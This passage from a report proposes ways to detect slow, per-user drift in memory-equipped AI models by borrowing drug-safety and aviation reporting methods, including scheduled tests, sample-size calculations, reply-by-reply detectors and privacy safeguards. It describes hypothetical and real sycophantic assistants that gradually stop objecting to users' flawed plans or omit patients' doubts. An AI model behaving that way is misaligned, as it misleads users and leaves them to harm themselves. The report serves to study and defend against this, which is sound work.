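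Such a tool could gradually adapt to a doctor who prefers short notes and start leaving out patients' doubts about their treatment. Each summary would look reasonable, and the doctor would approve it. A colleague who eventually noticed the pattern would need to know the product's legal status to tell whether MHRA's device rules cover it, though the omission could matter just as much if they don't.

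HTN reports that many makers of AI devices inside the boundary place their own products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, which leaves the regulator with limited knowledge of the products' risks and benefits. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) also describes responses to an official call for evidence in which people complained of under-reporting, inconsistent reporting and low awareness of the Yellow Card.

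### The National Commission's plan for monitoring

That call for evidence came from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025. It gathered views from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October.

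The Commission concluded that regulators had designed current approaches largely for "products that are more static" and easier to assess at one point in time. It expects that identifying and checking every change before sale will become impractical as more adaptive devices appear.

The main proposal in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) is to monitor AI devices continuously throughout their working life. New models would start with a limited authorisation and would have to perform well under close supervision before wider use. The public could search for safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. The Commission also wants an improved Yellow Card scheme, more regular performance reports and fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

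The most useful recommendation for slow drift is a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks. A manufacturer can report a decline without linking it to a date, an injured patient or a single event. Suppose that software for reading brain scans finds 92 of every 100 strokes in January and 86 in July. The manufacturer can detect the decline by comparing the software's results with patients' later diagnoses, and report it even if nobody has complained.

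This works only if the manufacturer measures the right thing in enough detail. An overall average could hide a steep decline at one hospital, so the manufacturer would need separate figures for each hospital. The manufacturer of an assistant with memory would need them for each user, or at least for groups of users with similar amounts of stored history.

A stroke detector also has a clear standard, because a later diagnosis can show that it was wrong. It is much less obvious how often an assistant should object to a business plan. A company could compare the assistant with its earlier behaviour, but it would have to decide that fewer objections counted as a decline.

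Most of the plan has yet to take effect. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices as they adapt. Next year it will begin consulting on which AI products should count as devices and how to classify them. In the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods with developers, the MHRA will try out ways to monitor devices after release. Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) confirms that applications opened in October.

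The consultation on classification may matter as much to someone like Owen as the monitoring. At one meeting, the National AI Commission discussed post-release oversight of AI systems sold directly to consumers. Monitoring that begins with medical devices could cover some of those products if the MHRA widens the definition of a medical device. It would still exclude an assistant that people use for songwriting or bakery leases, unless its maker also claimed that it could treat a medical condition.

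## Reporting features that would catch slow drift

Ruth's case never reached a reporting scheme because she noticed nothing, so the most helpful features would work early in the chain from a change to an action. Features that work later also matter, because a report about drift is of little use without records to check it against. Most of these features have been used in medicine or aviation, but the case for using them against per-user drift is still largely inferred from that experience.

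### A report that needs no harm

An AI company could add "it has changed" to the complaints in an assistant's feedback menu. The user would choose what is different, such as "agrees with me more" or "forgets things", and say roughly when the change began. Users wouldn't have to describe a harm, so the scheme could collect reports of hazards as well as incidents. A financial adviser whose assistant stops mentioning risks could report the change before a client lost money.

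Users already complain about changes informally, as they did within days of the GPT-4o update. A standard category for these complaints would let analysts count them by model version and length of use without reading every one. However, it would also attract a large number of reports about changes that people merely dislike, such as a new tone or a missing feature. Reports would jump after every update, including harmless ones.

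The bigger weakness is that people can report only a change they notice, so Ruth would have no reason to choose this category in May. The category would mainly help with knowing where to report and bothering to do it, the last two of the steps that reduced 1,000 harmed users to nine reports.

So that users don't have to rely on memory, the company could have the assistant show them, every three months, one of its replies from their first weeks beside a new reply to the same question. The assistant could then ask whether the new reply leaves out a problem mentioned in the old one. If it simply asked which reply they preferred, users might well choose the more flattering one.

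### Reports from people around the user

Second-hand reports can bring in cases that the user cannot report. FDA (2020) reviewed montelukast, an asthma drug with a suspected link to depression and other mental health problems, and found 82 reports of suicide, most of them from relatives or social media. But 48 of the 82 lacked information that reviewers needed to judge whether the drug was responsible, such as when symptoms began, what other medicines the patient took and whether the patient had a history of mental illness.

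Different reporters also find different incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department where staff reports identified the most new incidents, but reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped.

A form for Ruth's brother should ask about things he can observe, such as whether she still asks other people for advice and, if not, roughly when she stopped. It should not require the model version. The scheme could invite Ruth to add her side and link the two reports if she agrees. Some second-hand reports will be mistaken and a few malicious, perhaps from a former partner or a business rival, so the company should not restrict anyone's account because of one such report.

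This feature fails if the bystander has another explanation, as Ruth's brother did when he blamed overwork. Professionals could help by asking routine questions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that psychiatric assessments include a "technological history". A doctor who asked Owen about his use of chatbots would have a reason to connect it with his beliefs, and an accountant could ask Ruth how she had reached her decision.

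### Asking people at set times

All of these features still depend on somebody coming forward. Active surveillance means looking for harm in a defined group of users at set times, without waiting for reports. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* (Torre, Cary and colleagues, 2019) describes several drug schemes that do this. In prescription-event monitoring, which began in the UK in the early 1980s, researchers identify patients from their first prescriptions for a drug and send their family doctors a questionnaire about what has happened to the patients since. The median study covered 10,479 patients. A Dutch scheme sends web questionnaires directly to patients at fixed times after they start a drug.

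Following people up finds events that spontaneous reporting misses. In one study that Torre and colleagues reviewed, researchers followed 9,798 people after vaccination against Japanese encephalitis and found a rate of adverse events several times higher than the rate from the national surveillance system.

The best-known recent example is v-safe, a US system for people who have just had certain vaccines. According to CDC's *Help Promote V-safe to Vaccine Recipients*, participants get a short survey every day for a week and then once a week for up to six weeks. The first 10.1 million participants completed more than 151 million surveys, or about 15 each. CDC's *About V-safe* asks people to respond even if they have no side effects or don't know whether the vaccine caused them, so participants don't have to suspect the vaccine before they report. Six weeks is long enough to detect a side effect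 like a sore arm, but in that time the share of Ruth's replies that contained an objection would fall only from 40 to 34 per cent.

Direct questions also uncover problems that people know about but don't mention. *Switching to Vortioxetine in Patients with Poorly Tolerated Antidepressant-Related Sexual Dysfunction* puts the frequency of sexual problems with antidepressants at 15 to 20 per cent if doctors wait for patients to raise the subject, and at more than 60 per cent if they use a questionnaire.

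Ruth doesn't know about her problem, so she would probably answer no to "Has your assistant changed?" Questions about facts would work better, such as "When did the assistant last talk you out of something?" and "Who else did you consult about your last big decision?" In January she might answer "Tuesday" and "my brother", and in May "I can't remember" and "nobody". Neither May answer is a complaint, but an analyst with both sets could see that something had changed. The analyst couldn't tell from the answers whether it was Ruth or the assistant.

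Getting people to answer is difficult, and those who do may be unusual. In one Dutch study, *Intensive monitoring of duloxetine*, only 3.5 per cent of the patients starting the drug took part. In *A Texting- and Internet-Based Self-Reporting System for Enhanced Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, a US study, participation was 10.8 per cent in the least deprived areas and 5.1 per cent in the most deprived. People also tire of repeated questions. In *Understanding activity and physiology at scale*, the response rate to a monthly survey fell from 70 to 32 per cent within a year. The people who keep answering a survey about an assistant might be those who liked it most.

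Enrolling people automatically can help. In a Canadian vaccine study, *Impact of recruitment strategies on individual participation practices*, 41.5 per cent of automatically enrolled people completed the first survey, compared with 84.4 per cent of those who found the study themselves. But automatic enrolment reached so many more people that it produced about 100 times as many completed surveys.

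### Testing the assistant

Asking people about a harm doesn't help if they cannot perceive it. Vigabatrin, an epilepsy drug, can permanently narrow a patient's field of vision. *Adverse Ocular Effects of Systemic Medications* estimates that this happens to 30 to 50 per cent of patients, mostly after more than a year of treatment and usually without symptoms at first. *Visual electrophysiology in the assessment of toxicity and deficiency states* dates the first report of the damage to 1997 and says patients may not notice it until it is severe. Doctors therefore test patients' vision before treatment, every three months during it and after it ends.

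A company could use the replay method before anyone complains, by testing assistants on a similar schedule. Every three months, it would put the same set of questions to a copy of Ruth's assistant with her current notes in place. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes repeating tests of this kind and recording the model version, memory policy and settings with each result.

Suppose the test consists of 100 business plans, each with a serious flaw. Ruth's assistant would object to about 40 of them in January and 27 in early April. Two such tests typically differ by about seven by chance, so a fall of 13 would be suspicious, and it would be visible three months before she signs the lease.

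Four such tests a year would require 400 replies, compared with about 520 for Ruth's own questions. Testing everyone would be expensive, so a company would probably test a sample. The test could also miss the drift if the memory system retrieved Ruth's notes for questions about her second shop but not for questions about invented businesses. If engineers trained the model on the test questions, its score could stay high while its other advice got worse. *Machine Psychometrics* allows for a changing set of equivalent questions, which would make this less likely.

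### How many users to follow

A company that followed 3,000 users would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 1,000, because the chance that none of them is affected is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. A prescription-event study of 10,479 patients has the same chance of finding at least one case if the harm affects one patient in 3,500.

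A single case is useful only if it stands out, and a bad lease doesn't because some users would sign one even without drift. Suppose 5 in 1,000 users sign a bad lease each year and drift raises this to 6. Researchers would need about 86,000 users with drifting assistants and another 86,000 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Measuring the assistant's behaviour takes far fewer people. Researchers could test the same users' assistants in January and July and calculate the change for each. The number of users they need is

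(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the answer is about 785 users.

If each test has 40 questions and assistants object to about 40 per cent of them, chance alone gives the individual changes a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is then about one point, so 785 users would be enough to detect a fall in the average from 40 to 39 per cent.

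However, an average can hide a small group of assistants that drift badly. Suppose 1 per cent of assistants fall by 25 points, as Ruth's did, and the rest stay the same. The average would fall by only a quarter of a point, and researchers would need about 16,000 users to detect it. A sample of 785 would include about eight of the drifting assistants, but the average would not reveal them.

To find those eight, researchers need more questions per assistant, not more users. Suppose they flag every assistant whose objections fall by at least 20 points. With 40 questions in each test, they would catch about six of the eight but also flag about 30 assistants that had not drifted. With 100 questions, they would still catch about six, and false flags would drop to about two.

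### Records made before the complaint

When a user presses a report button, the software can automatically add details that the user is unlikely to know, such as the model version, the version of the memory software, the company's standing instructions and how long memory has been on. Similar details distinguished Eprex from other brands of epoetin alfa, and its new formula from the old one.

The memory's contents are harder to capture, because the company would have to save copies regularly, before anyone complained. If Ruth's assistant holds 200 notes of 100 characters each, one copy is about 20 kilobytes and a year of weekly copies is about one megabyte. For 500 million users, that is about 500 terabytes, which a company of that size could easily store.

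*Mi-Memory* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps stored notes, retrieved notes and any rollbacks visible for later inspection. Its developers tested functions such as recall and left the company that runs the product to enforce privacy. Their work suggests that engineers can build such records, but not that a company can keep them safely for millions of people. The records would also be less useful if the company had deleted the models that went with them.

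A report form could also ask for permission to attach conversations. With only the latest one, staff would see the assistant agreeing with Ruth about a lease but have nothing to compare it with. She could approve an early sample and a late one, such as the first and last forty replies about her second shop. Examples from users helped Anthropic's engineers diagnose the faults in Claude Code, though those faults were easier to reproduce than drift.

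Staff need time to read attachments, which may contain private details about other people, such as Ruth's landlord. People may also leave out whatever embarrasses them most, which could include the worst flattery. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, Ruth will have no early sample to attach unless she saved one herself.

### Exposure denominators and comparison groups

To calculate rates, a reporting scheme needs user counts for each month of use, with memory on and with it off. For drugs, user counts can come from sources other than the manufacturer. FDA's figure of 9.3 million Americans who received montelukast in 2018 came from a company that tracks prescriptions. AI assistants aren't dispensed through pharmacies, so researchers depend on the developers for user counts.

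OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has validated these figures. Developers could produce regular user counts at little cost, but they may resist publishing them, because counts grouped by how many months people have used a product would show competitors how quickly users give up on it. Giving rounded figures in confidence to whoever receives the incident reports might be an acceptable compromise.

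Even with denominators, researchers need a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the product. The FDA's Sentinel system can provide one from insurance claims, without anyone reporting a suspected reaction. Researchers used it to match about 457,000 asthma patients on montelukast with the same number on inhaled steroids. They found no significant increase in self-harm or hospital treatment for depression among the montelukast patients.

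FDA still gave montelukast its most prominent warning in March 2020, because reports kept arriving, many doctors and patients did not know about the existing warnings, and other allergy medicines were widely available. FDA also noted that claims data would miss patients who became unwell and stopped taking the drug without ever seeing a doctor about it.

Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation*, tried to fill this gap by adding medical records, including clinicians' written notes, to the claims. They started with 109,076 patients and again matched users of the two treatments. The share with any mental health or sleep problem after starting treatment was 46.5 per cent using claims alone and 67.4 per cent using the full records. Irritability, agitation and confusion appeared only in the notes.

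The problems were about as common in the comparison group, which took inhaled steroids, so the 67.4 per cent is less alarming than it would look alone. The rate with montelukast was 8 per cent higher using claims alone and 1 per cent higher using the full records. The small difference doesn't rule out a rare severe reaction, because a few extra cases would barely affect a total that includes two-thirds of the patients.

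For an assistant, the comparison group would be users without memory, and the company would have to choose them at random because people who turn memory off may differ from those who leave it on. *MemUse* (2026) describes a four-month trial, averaging 46.8 sessions per user, that randomly switched each user between types of memory from one session to the next. This design compares people with themselves, so it can help separate the effect of memory from differences between users. It is less suitable for measuring slow effects on users, because advice from one session can still influence them in the next.

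A company could measure those effects by leaving memory off for one group of users for six months. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between that group and a comparison group would take about 1,570 users in each. Rare outcomes, such as the extra bad leases, would take 86,000 in each, which is still fewer than one in 5,000 of a company's 500 million users. Users without memory would lose a useful feature, and some might leave. The comparison would also not reveal a fault that affected both groups, such as a sycophantic model update.

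### An independent receiver, and feedback

CSET recommends that AI incident reports go to a body independent of the company. It also recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, because each type has gaps. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

A button inside the assistant could send the report to the company and the outside body at the same time, so users would not have to look for a regulator. NASA's aviation scheme costs about $24 per report. At that price, 500,000 reports a year would cost about $12 million, though reading long conversations would probably cost more. The main danger is that the outside body would have users' accounts without evidence. Wei and Heim note that independent AI incident databases often lack the information needed to learn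 from incidents, so the outside body would need the power to obtain records from developers.

The receiver should also tell reporters what it found and warn other users. The evidence that individual replies increase reporting is weak because it comes mostly from health professionals explaining why they don't report. There is stronger evidence that public awareness helps. According to *Frequency of Sexual Dysfunction in Patients Treated with Desvenlafaxine*, the share of patients who raised sexual side effects of antidepressants without being asked rose from 14 per cent in 1997 to 20 per cent in 2001 and 44 per cent in 2019, possibly because patients and doctors had learned more about the problem.

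Warnings can fail to reach people, as FDA found with montelukast, and they can distort the reporting data. Reports about the drug increased around the time of FDA's first announcements in 2008. A scheme that warned users about flattering assistants would have to record the date of each warning and expect a similar increase in reports.

### Checking replies as the assistant writes them

A company can also check the assistant's ordinary replies for problems. In the Microsoft paper *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that software cannot measure psychological harm directly, because harm depends on the user and may emerge over many conversations. They propose detecting risky behaviour in each reply and adding up the detections over time.

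They chose eight behaviours. In four, the assistant claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. The other four are encouraging users to stay for its own sake, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising to agree whatever the evidence, and helping someone invade another person's privacy.

Their best detector first uses a classifier that needs little computing power to pick out suspicious replies, then has a language model judge only those. On replies that a person had labelled, 86 per cent of its flags were correct and it found 76 per cent of the real examples, averaged across the eight behaviours. The team also ran it on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with older OpenAI models. It flagged 1.5 per cent of them and needed 97.1 per cent fewer calls to the language model than judging every reply for every behaviour.

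In 705 conversations from a study of delusions linked to chatbots, the detections clustered together. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to do the same. For claims of emotion, the figure was 3.6. This supports adding up detections, but it doesn't show that conversations get worse over time. Some clustering would appear because certain conversations contain more of these behaviours throughout. Akpinar and colleagues also haven't yet linked the detections to what happened to users.

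Ruth's assistant might never trigger this detector, because it objects less often without promising to agree with her. Nobody could tell that from a single reply. The company would need a detector for real objections and a record of how often they appeared for each user. The detector could be inaccurate as long as its error rates stayed constant. If it always found 76 per cent of objections and raised no false flags, a fall in the objection rate from 40 to 15 per cent would appear as a fall from about 30 to 11 per cent. Analysts would still have to check that Ruth's questions had not changed.

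### Whether developers' logs make reports unnecessary

Developers can find some problems in their conversation logs without reports from users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer interactions with Claude from about a week in December 2025, using a method designed to protect privacy. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At the rates it found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. User reports could not produce estimates like these. A search of Ruth's logs could also reveal her drift even if she hadn't noticed it.

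But a week of conversations can't show a six-month trend, and logs contain only what people type. *Who's in Charge?* points out that someone may act on an assistant's advice, regret it and never return to say so. Ruth may not have told the assistant that she can't pay the rent or that she has stopped talking to her brother, and her logs won't include any advice she got from another company's chatbot.

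The developer also decides what to search for, how long to keep the logs and what to publish. OpenAI had extensive data on the GPT-4o update before release, but no test that tracked sycophancy. A company has little incentive to look for a fault that makes users happier.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in Microsoft's cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers as well as customers, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in the AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. Automated monitors reported the rest. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. These monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11 per cent compared with 3.8 per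 cent for other services.

These figures are weak evidence of how much drift users would report, because most of the severe incidents were slow services or failed deployments, and monitoring may have improved since 2024. The category closest to Ruth's problem, "invalid inference", made up 14.5 per cent of severe incidents, and Chen and colleagues note that users often reported these. People seem most useful for finding faults that nobody has built a monitor to detect.

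Reports and logs therefore work best together. If Ruth complained in September, staff could use her report to build a detector for missing objections, then run it on the logs of other accounts to learn how common the problem was.

### The privacy objection

To detect per-user drift, someone has to keep information about a person's conversations for months. Ruth's conversations mention her debts, and Owen's show signs of mental illness. A lender, an employer or an opposing lawyer might want to see these records. Sidhu and colleagues warn that replacing names with codes or combining people's data may not be enough to keep people anonymous, because researchers have studied ways to identify them from such data.

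One answer is to store less. The software could count replies and objections as the assistant wrote them, save the weekly totals and delete the text on the usual schedule. Ruth's half-year would shrink to 52 numbers, two for each of 26 weeks. But once the text was deleted, nobody could check whether the software had counted correctly.

Akpinar and colleagues suggest analysing only the assistant's replies, encrypting the results, limiting access to them and deleting them when no longer needed. They would validate detectors on artificial or outside conversations, so that staff did not routinely read customers' conversations. These measures reduce the exposure of customers' information but don't eliminate it, because the replies can still contain private details, such as Ruth's oven loan.

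They also advise against using detections to judge particular users or conversations, which is hard to reconcile with looking for per-user drift. The software could compare each account with its own past and show staff only the number of accounts that had drifted, grouped by length of use. It could also notify the affected users privately and let them decide whether to report.

The company could also follow only users who agree to it. A few thousand volunteers would be enough for many of the tests above, although they may use assistants differently from everyone else. For individual investigations, the company could encrypt the saved copies of a user's memory with a key that only the user holds. Ruth could then unlock the January copy when she reported in September. If she lost the key, the copy would be useless, but nobody could have read it without her consent.

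### The features compared

The ratings in the table are judgements. "Demonstrated" means evidence shows the feature helps with that kind of problem in the field named, and "inferred" means the rating is based on reasoning or on evidence about a different kind of problem. A sudden failure is a harmful reply or a breakdown that happens at one moment.

| Feature | Per-user drift | Shared change | Sudden failure |
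|---|---|---|---|
| "It has changed" category | Weak, because few users notice (inferred) | Strong (demonstrated in AI by informal complaints) | Weak, because ordinary complaints are enough (inferred) |
| Second-hand reports | Moderate (inferred) | Weak (inferred) | Strong if the user cannot report (demonstrated in medicine) |
| Questions to users at set times | Moderate if analysts compare answers over time (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) | Strong (demonstrated for vaccines) |
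| Scheduled tests of the assistant | Strong (inferred) | Strong (inferred) | Weak (inferred) |
| Automatic record of model version and memory | Strong once someone suspects a problem (inferred) | Strong for versions (demonstrated in medicine) | Moderate (inferred) |
| Attached conversations | Moderate if early ones survive (inferred) | Strong (demonstrated in AI) | Strong (inferred) |
| Exposure denominators | Strong if divided by length of use (inferred) | Strong (demonstrated in medicine) | Moderate (inferred) |
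| Comparison group without memory | Strong (inferred) | Weak if the change reaches both groups (inferred) | Weak (inferred) |
| Reply-by-reply detection | Moderate (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) | Strong for eight behaviours (demonstrated in AI) |
| Independent receiver | Moderate if it can obtain records (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) | Strong (demonstrated in aviation) |
| Feedback and public warnings | Moderate (demonstrated for slow drug harms) | Moderate (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) |
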